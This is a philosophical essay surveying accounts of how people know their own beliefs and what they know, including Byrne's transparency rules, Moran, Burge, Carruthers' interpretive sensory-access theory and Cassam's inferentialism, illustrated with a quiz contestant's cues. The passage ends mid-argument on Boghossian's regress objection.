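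Das and Salow can point to the third row, where she follows KNOW in 80 cases and merely tries to in the other 20. On their view, all 80 true verdicts could be second-order knowledge, including those on the eight known answers that she passed over when she used cues. But she can't tell the 80 cases from the 20. Das and Salow grant that people may have no reliable way of finding out whether they know something, but deny that people need one to know that they know it. A similar demand elsewhere would lead to scepticism. A woman standing in her kitchen presumably knows that she isn't in a perfect replica of it, though she would think the same if she were.

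That may be a good defence of her individual verdicts, but it doesn't help her decide which answers to look up. Suppose the quiz awards one point for each true "I know" and takes away five for each false one. She would score 80 − 100 = −20 with KNOW and 72 − 20 = 52 with cues.

A defender of KNOW could reply that the cues should affect which answers she believes. Something is wrong with saying "The capital is Canberra, but I don't know that it is." If her cues persuade her that she doesn't know an answer, perhaps she should stop believing it outright. She would then keep only the 76 answers she vouches for, and her attempts to follow KNOW would be right for 72 of them. But the improvement would come entirely from the cues. She would also stop believing eight answers that she knew and, if knowledge requires belief, would no longer know them.

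The contestant also illustrates how someone can have peculiar access without privileged access. Only she can use KNOW on her own answers. But an official with the answer card, who has no first-person method, would do much better than she does. If he said "She knows this one" whenever she was correct, he would be right in 80 cases out of 85, or 94%.

KNOW doesn't help with the feeling of knowing, because someone who can't produce an answer has no premise to start from. In one of Byrne's examples, Pam has her new colleague's name on the tip of her tongue and remembers on the train home that it is Andy. In the office she couldn't reason "His name is Andy, so I know his name," but she could have used the feeling to judge, correctly, that she knew it.

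### Knowing one's beliefs from the outside

Transparency, then, doesn't show that cues can't provide second-order knowledge, since there may be more than one way to get it. But some philosophers think that there is something wrong with learning about one's own attitudes from evidence, however reliable it is. The best known is Richard Moran, who also starts from Evans. In his view, people can find out what they believe by considering reasons because what they believe depends on the conclusion they reach. In a passage that Cassam quotes, Moran asks what right he has to think that reasons for expecting rain have anything to do with what he believes about rain. His answer is that anyone who is thinking a question through has to assume that she will believe what she concludes. (Cassam objects that this assumption makes the resulting self-knowledge inferential after all.)

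Moran contrasts this with a patient whose analyst has convinced her that she believes someone betrayed her. The evidence is good, and the analyst is right. Yet when she asks herself whether this person betrayed her, she finds no reason to think so. She can report the belief but can't speak her mind by saying "He betrayed me." Moran calls such self-knowledge alienated, because she knows about her belief only in the way she might know about a stranger's.

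The patient in Moran's example is supposed to know what she believes, so the example doesn't show that inferred self-knowledge is impossible. Analysts can be wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who trusts her therapist and comes to believe, falsely, that she resents her mother. But any source of evidence can mislead. Moran argues that inference can't be the ordinary way people know their beliefs, because it bypasses their reasons for holding them.

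Inferring an attitude from evidence also seems to alienate people from it only in special cases. A course handout from MIT makes this reply, asking why anyone should feel alienated from an attitude that fits with everything else she thinks. Suppose a man infers from his spending that he believes his job is secure. If he also thinks that it is secure, and can say why, he has no reason to feel estranged from the belief. By contrast, a father in an example by M. G. F. Martin, which Cassam retells, realises both that he is convinced his son is a great painter and that he has too little evidence for it. The father is estranged from his conviction because he can't defend it, however he found out about it.

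Moran's account doesn't carry over easily from belief to knowledge. The contestant can come to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia by making up her mind that it is, but she can't come to know it that way. She can still be alienated from her knowledge, as Radford's reluctant examinee was. He learned from his score that he had known when Queen Elizabeth died, though at the time he could see no reason to trust the date. The contestant isn't alienated in this way, because she believes her answer and would defend it. But when she asks whether she also knows it, she has to consider whether her memory might have failed her, and it is sensible for her to look at herself somewhat from the outside to do that.

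Matthew Boyle also thinks that BEL leaves people alienated. He calls the inference from "p" to "I believe that p" mad, because a fact about the weather, for example, is not evidence of what anyone believes. If someone is asked why she thinks she believes that it is raining, "Because it is raining" is a very odd answer. Boyle argues instead that a rational person who believes something already knows, at least tacitly, that she believes it. Reflection only makes this knowledge explicit, so she has nothing to infer.

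Das and Salow accept that rules like BEL and KNOW don't start from evidence for their conclusions, but they deny that following these rules is unreasonable. They argue that the resulting beliefs are safe and that reasoning like that of the man with the address book seems natural. *Eyes Directed Outward* sides with Boyle on the inference, and argues that if a person reaches a safe belief by reasoning that she ought to see is bad, it is doubtful that she has knowledge. Treating BEL as an automatic habit instead of an inference would avoid this problem, but the habit would then need a special mechanism, which Byrne wanted to do without.

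Boyle objects to rules that start from facts about the world, and his objection doesn't apply to cues. If an answer came to mind at once, that is a good reason to think that one knows it. His own account also can't be extended very far. If someone who firmly believes an answer also tacitly takes herself to know it, then the contestant takes herself to know all 100 answers and is wrong about 20 of them, as she was when she tried to follow KNOW.

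### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

Sydney Shoemaker argued that people do not perceive their own minds. If they did, he thought, someone could lose this inner sense and remain otherwise normal. He called such a person self-blind. Suppose George is intelligent and rational and understands what beliefs are, but can find out what he believes only as other people can, by observing what he says and does.

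Shoemaker argues that George would see something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." If George thought it was raining and someone asked whether he believed it was, he would see that he ought to say yes. He would also see the point of telling other people what he believes when they are working together. He would end up talking and acting exactly like someone who knows his own beliefs in the usual way. Shoemaker concludes that there is no good reason to deny that George knows his own beliefs, and so that a rational person cannot be self-blind.

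George might behave this way because he has worked out that BEL is a good rule to follow. His rationality would then enable him to find out what he believes, but it wouldn't follow that believing something already includes knowing that one believes it. Either way, the argument concerns people who could learn about their beliefs only from evidence. George could have ordinary self-knowledge and also learn from his diary that he has been more pessimistic than he thought.

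Blindness to one's own knowledge is much easier to imagine. The contestant passed over eight answers she knew, and she wasn't being irrational, because her cues were weak. An argument like Shoemaker's might still show that a rational person who asserts something must be ready to say that she knows it, because "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" also sounds wrong. But she would be equally ready to say so when she was mistaken. Being rational can't guarantee that she is right about what she knows, because what she knows depends partly on the world.

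### Reasoning critically about one's own beliefs

Tyler Burge has two arguments that people know some of their own thoughts without evidence. The simpler one concerns judgements that make themselves true. In an example Cassam discusses, someone judges "I am thinking that writing requires concentration." To judge this, she has to think that writing requires concentration, so she can't be wrong. But the argument works only for thoughts she is having at that moment. Judging "I know that writing requires concentration" doesn't make it true that she knows it.

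The more ambitious argument starts from critical reasoning, in which people examine their own beliefs and correct them. Suppose a juror realises that she believes the defendant guilty only because of a witness who has since admitted to lying. She ought to give up the belief at once. If she found the same fault in another juror's belief, she could try to persuade him, but she couldn't correct his belief by changing her own mind. Burge argues that if people knew their own beliefs only as they know other people's, finding a fault in a belief of their own wouldn't directly give them a reason to revise it. Since people do reason critically, he concludes, they must have a different kind of warrant for their judgements about what they believe. He calls this warrant an entitlement, which a person can have without citing evidence or being able to explain it.

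Burge adds that this kind of self-knowledge isn't subject to brute error, his term for error "that indicates no rational failure and no malfunction" (quoted in *Eyes Directed Outward*). Perception is subject to such error, since someone with excellent eyesight can mistake a good wax apple for a real one. If Burge is right, people can't be wrong about their own beliefs in this way, at least when they know them as critical reasoners do.

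People can be wrong about whether they know something even when their reasoning and memory are not at fault. Suppose a quiz contestant learned a capital from an excellent atlas whose only misprint was in that entry. She remembers the entry correctly and was right to trust the atlas, but she is mistaken when she says "I know this". So the entitlement Burge describes can't cover second-order knowledge, or at least can't protect it from such errors in the way he thinks it protects knowledge of one's beliefs.

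Critical reasoning often involves asking whether one knows something. The juror may wonder whether she knows that the defendant was in town that night or merely believes it. To answer, she has to consider who told her and how well she remembers it, which is the kind of evidence she would use to judge another juror. Burge can accept that some self-knowledge comes from such evidence, since he argues that people couldn't reason critically if all of it did.

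His argument may still matter for how people get their cues. Before the contestant can decide whether she knows that Canberra is the capital, she needs an answer in mind and some sense of how readily it came. Her friend has to rely on her to tell him how familiar the answer feels. Byrne argues that inferences about one's own mind have to start somewhere, and that some self-knowledge must therefore rest on no evidence. If she must know how an answer feels before she can use the feeling as a cue, she may know it by a first-person method. She and her friend can then make the same inference from that feeling to whether she knows the answer.

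## Carruthers: self-knowledge as interpretation of sensory evidence

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, makes a similar distinction between how an answer feels and what the feeling shows. He thinks people can introspect what they see, hear and imagine, including the words they say to themselves. But to find out what they believe, want or have decided, they have to interpret this evidence, using the same faculty they use to interpret other people. If he is right, the contestant who judges by cues has no better method.

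### One faculty for everyone

Carruthers's interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory is about how we know our own attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and decisions. He sets it out in three claims in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*.

The first is that all our knowledge of attitudes, our own and other people's, comes from a single "mindreading" faculty. This faculty works out what people think and want from what they say and do, relying on tacit principles such as that people know what they have seen and prefer what they choose.

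The second claim is that this faculty has only sensory evidence to work with. When someone attends to a sight, a sound, a mental image or her own inner speech, it becomes available to many systems in her mind at once. The third claim, which follows from the second, is that the faculty has to interpret this evidence, because none of it is itself a belief or a decision. To do so, it draws on her situation, her behaviour and whatever else is going on in her mind.

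Fuller, commenting on the theory, suggests that people may have separate faculties for judging themselves and judging others, because they judge themselves partly by sensations, such as hunger or posture, that they never get from anyone else. Carruthers replies that one faculty can have many kinds of input. Nobody concludes that people have three number senses because they can estimate how many dots they see, how many beeps they hear and how many times they have tapped a finger.

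ISA is compatible with a good deal of privileged access, as a review of Carruthers' book *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. The contestant can hear her own inner speech and her friend can't, so she often has more evidence to go on. Carruthers treats it as an open question whether people are more accurate about themselves than about others. But he denies the stronger authority that philosophers usually have in mind, on which other people can't normally correct what someone says about her own attitudes. Being right 80% of the time about oneself and 75% of the time about others would fall well short of that authority.

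### From a question to "I know this"

Suppose the quiz host asks the contestant for the capital of Australia. On ISA, her judgement that she knows it could come about like this:

1. She searches her memory for the capital. At this stage she is thinking about Australia, not about herself.
2. She says "Canberra" in inner speech. The word comes quickly, along with a feeling of confidence.
3. She attends to the word and the feeling, which makes them available to her mindreading faculty.
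4. The faculty interprets "Canberra" as something she believes, as it would if someone else had said it in a firm voice. It interprets the speed and the feeling as signs of confidence.
5. She concludes, "I know this."

The example isn't Carruthers' own, and its last step goes beyond the judgement he describes, that one is confident. To conclude that she knows, she also needs a principle something like "people who answer quickly and confidently usually know".

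Carruthers thinks that someone who is asked whether she believes something usually just consults her memory about the world and says "I believe so", without first forming a belief about her belief. On his view, she forms that second belief afterwards, when she hears her own answer and believes it.

This is close to the transparency method, but Carruthers denies that the method can produce self-knowledge of belief without interpretation. If "whales are mammals" comes to mind in inner speech, the faculty has to interpret the words. If the judgement is silent, he argues, the faculty would need a way to detect it, which would amount to an inner sense. One objection, from the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that people constantly reason from their beliefs without first detecting them. If someone can conclude that whales are warm-blooded from the fact that they are mammals, then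 on this view she should be able to conclude in the same way that she believes they are mammals.

That seems a fair objection to ISA as a theory of all self-knowledge of belief. It matters less for second-order knowledge, because a person following the corresponding rule for knowledge would still need cues to tell what she knows from what she mistakenly believes.

### Why the interpreting goes unnoticed

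People sometimes wonder what a friend meant, but they hardly ever wonder what they meant by their own inner speech. Carruthers suggests that the mindreading faculty produces a quick first interpretation of anyone's words. It prompts further thought about another person's words if that interpretation has little support, has a serious rival or would have bad consequences if wrong, but the first interpretation of one's own words almost always stands.

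He explains the difference by two rules that he thinks the faculty contains: if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it, and if she thinks she isn't in it, she isn't. These rules are useful shortcuts for understanding other people, who are usually right about what they think. When a person applies them to herself, they leave no room for error, so there seems to be nothing to check.

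Inner speech is also easy to interpret correctly. Someone who has been discussing money will hear "bank" as a place that lends it. Similarly, the thoughts that lead a person to say something to herself have already brought the right meanings to mind.

Carruthers uses the two rules to explain why philosophers in Europe, China and India have so often thought that people can't be wrong about their own minds. Dominic Murphy, another commentator, doubts that ordinary people think this, since they readily ask each other "Is that what you really want?" Carruthers takes this question to be about sincerity. Even if Murphy is right, the impression of knowing one's beliefs directly is poor evidence against ISA, because a fast, unconscious interpretation would also feel direct.

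### Essays against one's own opinion

Carruthers' main evidence comes from confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own attitudes or conduct. He describes a type of experiment, run many times, in which students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of one. The experimenters make some students feel they have little choice, for instance by reminding them that they have already agreed to take part. The others sign a statement that they are taking part freely.

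Afterwards, students who felt they had little choice report the same opinion of the rise as before, but those who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition, or even some support, though their essays are typically no more persuasive than the others'.

When people freely write essays they disagree with, they seem to change their reported opinions more out of guilt than because of the essays' arguments. They feel bad after writing, and stop feeling bad once they have reported an opinion that fits what they wrote. In 1989, Scher and Cooper found that people also changed their reported opinions after writing essays they agreed with, if they were led to think the essays would do harm.

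Later experiments gave people several ways to feel better, and they took whichever came first. When students were first asked how much tuition fees matter, they said the issue was unimportant, although they had rated it as important a few weeks earlier. They then reported that they opposed the rise as strongly as ever.

According to Carruthers, a student who is asked for her opinion imagines various answers and gives the one that feels best. She hears herself say that she doesn't much mind the rise, and her mindreading faculty interprets this as it would anyone's sincere remark, leaving her with a false belief about what she believes.

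This is hard to explain if the student has an inner sense. Asking her about fees ought to bring her real opinion to mind. If she could detect it there, she would realise that she was lying. That should make her feel worse, but she feels better.

Murphy replies that the students may have changed their minds, in which case their reports would be accurate. People often change their minds for bad reasons, which could include wanting to feel better. Carruthers points out that the students' opinions don't shift unless someone asks about them, and he knows of no mechanism by which a question would replace one belief with another. The order of the questions counts against a change of mind before the questions began. But it can't rule out a change caused by the question itself, since the student would give the same answer whether the question changed the belief or the student misreported it. Carruthers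 accepts that no single body of data settles the matter and argues that ISA best explains all the data together.

### Occasional error or a pattern

Many defenders of direct access accept that people confabulate. Nichols and Stich, and Goldman in his later work on the mind, hold that people sometimes detect their attitudes directly and sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers objects that they can't say when people do which. The students were reporting ordinary opinions in answer to a direct question, exactly the kind of case where an inner sense ought to work.

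ISA predicts that people will be mistaken about themselves when they have cues that would mislead them about somebody else. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, cites work by the psychologist Daryl Bem in which people's explanations of their own attitudes closely matched their explanations of other people's. The essays fit the prediction less neatly. By Carruthers' own account, the student says something misleading because she wants to feel better, and people don't ordinarily decide what strangers believe by what would cheer them up. He can reply that the wish affects only what she says, and that anyone who heard her say it would make the same mistake.

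Georges Rey thinks the experiments show only that people sometimes fail to use an ability they have. People who are concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain view, and nobody infers that they can't see. Rey proposes that mental processes leave tags on what they produce, as a computer adds ".doc" or ".jpg" to a file name. People can use these tags to tell a hope from a fear, but they don't always notice them. He says Carruthers could refute this only by showing that people fail in every case.

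Carruthers replies that he needs only a pattern of failure that ISA predicts and that its rivals have to explain after the fact. He compares tags that go unnoticed whenever an experimenter looks for them to fairies at the bottom of the garden.

Carruthers is right that an occasional error can be good evidence about how people reach their judgements, if it is the kind of error one method would produce. But such errors don't show how often people are wrong, as Rey correctly points out. The experimenters set out to mislead people, as Koriat did with his deceptive questions. Carruthers also agrees that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable.

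Rey also describes lying awake at night with an ache in his leg and a jingle in his head, when an image of an argument with a neighbour comes to mind. He knows at once that he resents her. The image alone would fit guilt or shame just as well, and he isn't doing anything he could interpret. Carruthers suggests that Rey has other evidence, including inner speech and slight movements of his face. Carruthers adds that nobody knows how accurate people are at such moments, because they forget most of what passes through their minds. Rimkevičius reports a pilot study in which people resting in a brain scanner described about as much imagery and other sensory experience as usual. This result fits Carruthers's view, but the sample was very small.

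The evidence about decisions has changed since Carruthers' book. According to Rimkevičius, critics found serious flaws in two studies Carruthers had relied on. Better studies have since shown that people sometimes deny making decisions they made. In experiments on "choice blindness", including one with jams and teas, people sometimes confirm that they made one choice when they had made another.

### Conscious intentions

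Peters (2014), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, challenges ISA with the case of a patient with two rare disorders. As Rimkevičius describes it, both of the patient's hands made inappropriate movements, but the patient said that only the right hand's were intentional. It is hard to see why the patient was mistaken about the left hand if the mindreading faculty was working, or correct about the right hand if it was damaged.

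Rimkevičius replies on Carruthers' behalf that the case is just as puzzling if people have an inner sense. If the inner sense was damaged, why was the patient right about the right hand? If the mindreading faculty had taken over for that hand, why didn't it do the same for the left? The case seems hard for any of the theories to explain, and a single patient is a weak basis for choosing between them.

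### Whether uncertainty is about oneself

Carruthers' work on metacognition bears more directly on second-order knowledge. Psychologists define metacognition as thinking about one's own thinking. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, take this to mean that a metacognitive process must represent other mental processes and not just control them. Attention, for example, controls perception but doesn't represent it. Likewise, a feeling of uncertainty might make the contestant slow down without her learning anything about her mind. On Carruthers' view, metacognition begins only when she interprets the feeling and judges that she is unsure.

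Carruthers and Williams take as their test case experiments in which monkeys can skip difficult trials. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong answer leads to a boring delay, and skipping leads straight to the next trial. Macaques skip more often as the trials get harder, and some researchers conclude that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys are responding to risk. On their account, a monkey imagines choosing an answer, expects it to turn out badly and prefers to skip.

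Capuchin monkeys at first made little sensible use of the skip option. But they were choosing between two answers, so even a blind guess succeeded half the time. When Beran and colleagues gave them six answers to choose from, they began to skip when it made sense. Suppose a reward is worth 1 to a monkey, a delay costs it 0.5 and skipping is worth nothing. The value of a guess is then:

Two answers: (1/2 × 1) − (1/2 × 0.5) = 0.25

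Six answers: (1/6 × 1) − (5/6 × 0.5) = −0.25

The monkey should therefore guess in the easier game and skip in the harder one. This fits an explanation based on risk, but a monkey that was aware of its uncertainty would also have more reason to act on that uncertainty when guessing brought poor rewards.

Better evidence comes from a study of people by Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams. They gave two tasks to autistic adults and a matched group of non-autistic adults. One was modelled on the monkeys' game, and in the other, participants said how confident they were. If both tasks involve monitoring one's own uncertainty, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. But the correlation was almost zero in both groups.

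The autistic adults did as well as the others on the skipping task but worse on the confidence task. Mindreading test scores helped to predict performance only on the confidence task. ISA predicts these results if people judge their own confidence by mindreading. But mindreading and judging one's own confidence might also be related because they use shared concepts, such as being sure, even if people apply those concepts to themselves differently than to others. Carruthers and Williams also admit that skipping could involve a separate kind of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so.

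In 2019 they explained curiosity similarly. A hungry monkey that searches for food is in a state with the content *where the food is*, and it needn't represent its own ignorance. In later work, Carruthers distinguishes model-based metacognition, which uses some theory of how minds work, from model-free metacognition, which doesn't. He still finds no good evidence that animals have the first kind. But he now thinks that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content *unknown*, and that animals use a signal of how hard their minds are working to decide how much mental effort to make. These would be simple, nonconceptual forms of metacognition, which a creature could have without a concept of a mind.

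A signal meaning *unknown* is quite close to a feeling of not knowing, but an animal that lacks the concept of knowledge still has no second-order knowledge.

### Proust's objection

The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks that Carruthers overlooks how well such feelings work without any mindreading. In *How does metacognition work?*, she considers someone who feels that she knows a name but can't yet recall it. Her brain can predict whether she will succeed by using signs of how the search is going, such as how soon neural activity begins and how strong and coherent it is. It doesn't have to identify the name or classify her state as a memory. Proust cites single-cell recordings which suggest that rats evaluate their own perceptual decisions in this way.

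Proust (2019) calls this ability procedural metacognition. She thinks it is a serious problem for ISA, because animals that can't read minds as people do can still tell when they are likely to be right.

Carruthers replies that ISA is about knowledge of attitudes. He accepts that feelings of ease or difficulty help people to manage their thinking, and doesn't mind if Proust calls this "procedural self-knowledge". He denies only that uninterpreted feelings are about people's thinking.

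Proust's best evidence is a 2010 experiment by Koriat and Ackerman in which people studied pairs of items for as long as they liked. They correctly took a long time spent on a pair as a sign that they were less likely to remember it. People who watched somebody else study assumed instead that more time would mean better memory. People therefore seem to judge their own memory by a different method from the one they use for other people's.

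Carruthers thinks that the learners' mindreading faculty had learned the right rule from first-hand experience, and that they couldn't state the rule because people aren't normally aware of what the faculty has learned. The watchers lacked that experience, so they relied on common sense. If that is right, watchers who got enough feedback about other people's study times should learn to judge as the learners did. Without a test of this prediction, the experiment shows that the two groups used different rules but not that they used different faculties.

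In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan takes a position between the two sides. He notes that judging a question to be difficult needn't involve thinking about oneself, any more than judging a room to be hot does. But someone who has the concept of knowledge can then infer that she doesn't know the answer. The monkeys' ability would then be one part of the human ability to recognise ignorance. Langland-Hassan thinks this ability is different from understanding other people, so he doesn't accept ISA. But he too thinks that a feeling of difficulty contributes to judgements about what one knows, and that reaching those judgements takes a further inference.

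### What would make it knowledge

ISA explains how people form beliefs about their own attitudes, but it doesn't follow that these beliefs are knowledge. Jordi Fernández raises this problem with the example of someone who says to herself, "University fees should not be raised." He argues that she can know from this that she believes it only if she has reason to think that her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. She could get that reason only by checking her inner speech against beliefs she already knew about in some other way.

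Carruthers answers that a listener can learn what a friend thinks from what he says without making such a check. If there is no sign of deceit, she believes the interpretation that her mindreading faculty produces, and this belief is knowledge as long as the process is generally reliable. He says the same about knowing one's own thoughts. The experiments do not support this reliabilist premise, and a person could accept everything ISA implies about psychology and still reject the premise.

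With that premise, ISA can be combined with the reliabilist argument for second-order knowledge. ISA adds only that the contestant judges that she knows an answer by interpreting sensory evidence. Carruthers' remark that people are generally reliable about their attitudes doesn't show that such interpretation is reliable enough, because a person can be reliable about what she believes without being reliable about what she knows. When the contestant interprets "Canberra" as a sincere judgement, she learns that she believes it. To tell whether she knows it, she has to rely on how quickly and confidently the answer came, and those cues are misleading on deceptive questions.

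If ISA is true but interpretation cannot provide knowledge, hardly anyone knows what they believe or want, since people have almost no other way to find out. A philosopher who thinks that such knowledge requires a first-person method must therefore either dispute Carruthers' psychology or accept that people have very little such knowledge.

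## Cassam: self-knowledge as inference from evidence

Quassim Cassam also thinks that people know their own attitudes from evidence, but he is as interested in what justifies their beliefs about themselves as in the psychology. He calls his view inferentialism and defends it in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). In the simplest case, someone uses evidence to infer that she has a certain attitude. If the evidence is good enough and the inference is sound, she knows that she has it. By "sound" he can't mean that the conclusion has to be true, because he allows the evidence to be inconclusive.

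Cassam's view is about standing attitudes, which people keep even when asleep, such as the belief that Sacramento is the capital of California. He treats judging and deciding, which are events, separately. Evidence for an attitude is anything that makes it more likely that the person has it, so it includes her inner speech, dreams and passing feelings as well as her behaviour. Cassam claims that inference is a key source of such knowledge, but not that it is the only one.

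She also needs some idea of what her evidence shows. She can't learn what she wants from a pang of envy unless she takes envy as a sign of wanting. Cassam says that such assumptions make up an implicit theory of mind. This may seem like too much theory to expect of ordinary people, an embarrassing objection for Cassam because he spends much of his book accusing other philosophers of describing an ideally rational creature, *Homo philosophicus*, instead of human beings. He replies that these inferences are often quick, effortless and barely conscious, and that the assumptions behind them usually go unstated. Some of the inferences are also bad, and he thinks this is why people can be wrong about their own attitudes.

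Knowledge can be called inferential because of how someone reached a belief or because of what justifies it. In *What Asymmetry?*, Cassam (2015) gives the example of Marvin, who sees his partner Maria's look of incredulity at a talk and knows at once that she thinks the speaker is mistaken. He may not notice himself inferring anything. But his belief is justified only if he is also justified in believing that she looks that way because of the speaker rather than because of indigestion. Since his justification comes partly from his justification for another belief, Cassam counts his knowledge as inferential, however quickly he reached it.

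### Inference, observation or nothing

One of Cassam's arguments works by elimination. It starts from three options that Paul Boghossian set out in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989):

1. If people know their own attitudes, they know them by inference, by inner observation or on the basis of nothing.
2. They don't know them by inner observation.
3. They don't know them on the basis of nothing.
4. They do know them.
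5. So they know them by inference.

Boghossian didn't draw this conclusion. He found serious problems with all three options and presented the result as a paradox, because he took it for granted that people know their own minds.

His case for premise 2 rests on the widely held view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined two physically identical people, one who grew up with water and one who grew up with a liquid that seems the same but isn't H2O. On this view, they have different thoughts when they say "water", and it is hard to see how either could discover which thought she has just by looking inward.

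Premise 3 is plausible because self-knowledge seems to be an achievement, unlike knowing "I am here now", which anyone can do without finding anything out. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, some adults are better than others at reporting them, and everyone sometimes gets them wrong. A natural explanation is that people differ in how well placed they are with respect to the evidence. Matthew Boyle would reject the premise, because he thinks that believing something already involves tacitly knowing that one believes it. Cassam answers that people can have racist or sexist beliefs without realising it.

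Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is weaker than inferentialism, because Alex Byrne's rule BEL, which goes from "p" to "I believe that p", is an inference but not one from evidence. Cassam shares Boyle's doubt that a fact about the weather gives anyone a reason to think that she believes something. The doubt is fair, but it isn't part of the elimination. In a footnote to *What Asymmetry?*, Cassam says he is assuming that "non-inferential" and "not based on evidence" are equivalent, and admits that this may be wrong. In *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, Gertler complains that the book mentions theories like Byrne's only in passing, although its objections to Richard Moran's version of the transparency method don't apply to them.

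### Katherine's question

The argument by elimination doesn't show what inferring one's own attitudes is like, so Cassam adds an example. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a young mother, Katherine, who hears the words "have another" in her head while watching her son sleep. She can't tell whether they were a question, an answer or something else. Later, as she puts away clothes he has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it seems right. She may feel at ease with it, or she may think "No, that's not it" and go back to her imaginings.

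Lawlor calls these feelings, images and words internal promptings. Katherine is trying to work out what is causing them, and a desire for another child would explain them well. Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, had already argued that people sometimes discover their beliefs in this way too. Cassam's argument from the example can be set out as follows:

1. Katherine learns that she wants another child from her feelings, memories and imaginings.
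2. These are evidence of her desire, and she infers the desire from them.
3. There is nothing abnormal about finding out what one wants in this way.
4. So inference from evidence is a normal way to know one's own desires.

*Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* (2016) questions premise 2. Evidence is usually distinct from what it is evidence of, as footprints are distinct from the person who left them. But if Romeo misses Juliet and wakes up thinking of her every day, these things seem to be part of his love for her. The reviewer thinks inferentialism can survive this objection by allowing people to infer a whole from one of its parts. The problem hardly arises for the contestant's cues, because how quickly "Canberra" comes to mind isn't part of knowing the capital of Australia.

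The conclusion is that inference is *a* normal way to know one's desires, but Cassam wants to say that it is *the* normal way. Lawlor doesn't go that far. She grants that a desire for something as simple as a cool drink may be self-intimating, meaning that nobody could have it without knowing about it. Cassam replies that this wouldn't explain how the person knows, which might be by unconscious inference. He prefers a single theory for easy and difficult cases. He also points out that someone who tells a waiter "I'd like something cool to drink" is mainly ordering a drink, not reporting on her mind.

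The *Review* calls Cassam's appeal to unconscious inference ad hoc unless he has independent evidence for it. It also asks what evidence a person could be inferring from when she knows that she believes she is wearing socks. These objections seem right. Katherine's case shows that people can learn their own attitudes by inference, but it can't show that they do so when they notice no effort.

### A dollar or twenty

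Cassam's third argument appeals to psychology. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith randomly divided sixty students into three groups, all of which did long, repetitive tasks. They then paid students in one group $1 each, and students in another $20 each, to tell a waiting student that the tasks were enjoyable. The third group only did the tasks. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those who got $20, whose ratings were similar to the third group's.

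Daryl Bem explained this by supposing that the students judged themselves as an onlooker would. Twenty dollars is reason enough to praise a dull task, so the praise is weak evidence of one's real opinion. A student who praised it for only a dollar lacked that reason, so he concluded that he must have enjoyed it. Bem held more generally that when people's internal cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in the same position as an outside observer.

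Cassam doesn't claim that this proves inferentialism, and he notes that Bem's theory is controversial among psychologists. Carruthers instead explains similar experiments by people's wish to feel better about what they have done. The experiment is also better evidence that people infer their attitudes than that they come to know them by doing so. The tasks were equally dull for everyone, and chance decided who got a dollar, so the students who got it probably hadn't enjoyed the tasks any more than the others had. Unless drawing the inference changed their attitude, it gave them a false belief about themselves.

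### Looking out of the window

Many beliefs about oneself are much easier to reach than Katherine's. Asked whether she believes that it is raining, someone can just look out of the window. Moran calls such knowledge immediate, although on his account she has to assume that she will believe what she concludes. In *What Asymmetry?*, Cassam argues that she is therefore making an inference:

- It is raining.
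- What I believe about the rain is whatever I conclude about it.
- So I believe that it is raining.

Cassam calls the second line the linking assumption. She is justified in her conclusion only if she is justified in making this assumption, so her knowledge is inferential.

Moran could reply that the linking assumption makes the belief possible without justifying it. Perhaps nobody can recognise a pig without knowing that pigs are animals, but that knowledge is no reason to think there is a pig in front of them. Cassam answers that Moran would have to show that the linking assumption works this way, and hasn't. Cassam can also apply the linking assumption to the socks. If people use the transparency method there, one supporting proposition is that they believe what they conclude.

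### How Katherine differs from her friend

Boghossian thinks it is obvious that people normally know their own thoughts directly and other people's indirectly. If you think "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias", you know immediately that you thought it, before the thought could affect your behaviour. Cassam replies that the example is a passing thought rather than a standing attitude, and that behaviour isn't the only kind of evidence. He adds that the feeling of immediacy shows at most that people don't notice inferring anything. It can't show whether their justification depends on other things they are justified in believing, because they couldn't feel such dependence.

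Cassam accepts a difference between knowing oneself and knowing others, but he thinks it lies in the kinds of evidence people typically use. Katherine's friend Melissa also wonders whether Katherine wants another child. Melissa has to go by what Katherine says and does, while Katherine can go by her own daydreams and feelings. Only Katherine has direct access to these, so in one sense her way of knowing is peculiar to her. But both women infer the answer from evidence, and Katherine can share hers by telling Melissa about it.

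Some philosophers think people know their own attitudes without inference, because they make them. Someone who decides after some thought that he wants to go to Italy seems to know what he wants because he has made up his mind. Cassam compares him with a factory worker who makes souvenir models of Buckingham Palace, each supposed to have 27 windows. She may know without looking that the one she has just made has 27. But she might have miscounted, so she knows this only because she knows what she was trying to make and that her attempts usually succeed. Her knowledge looks like inference too, though it is debatable how closely forming an attitude resembles making a model.

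Moran objects that attitudes known from evidence are alienated. Cassam replies that Katherine can regard her desire as fully her own, perhaps all the more because it fills her dreams. He adds that the objection can also apply to Moran's own method. Suppose a woman who has never wanted children persuades herself that she ought to want them, because she may later regret not having any, and ends up with some desire for a child. She knows of this desire through her reasons, as Moran recommends, yet it may still feel alien to her.

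### Knowing the evidence

Boghossian argues that some self-knowledge can't be inferential. Suppose a woman infers that she believes one thing from her belief in another. Internalists say the inference justifies her conclusion only if she knows that she has the other belief and that it supports the conclusion. But if all self-knowledge is inferential, she must have inferred that she has the other belief from yet another one, and so on without end.

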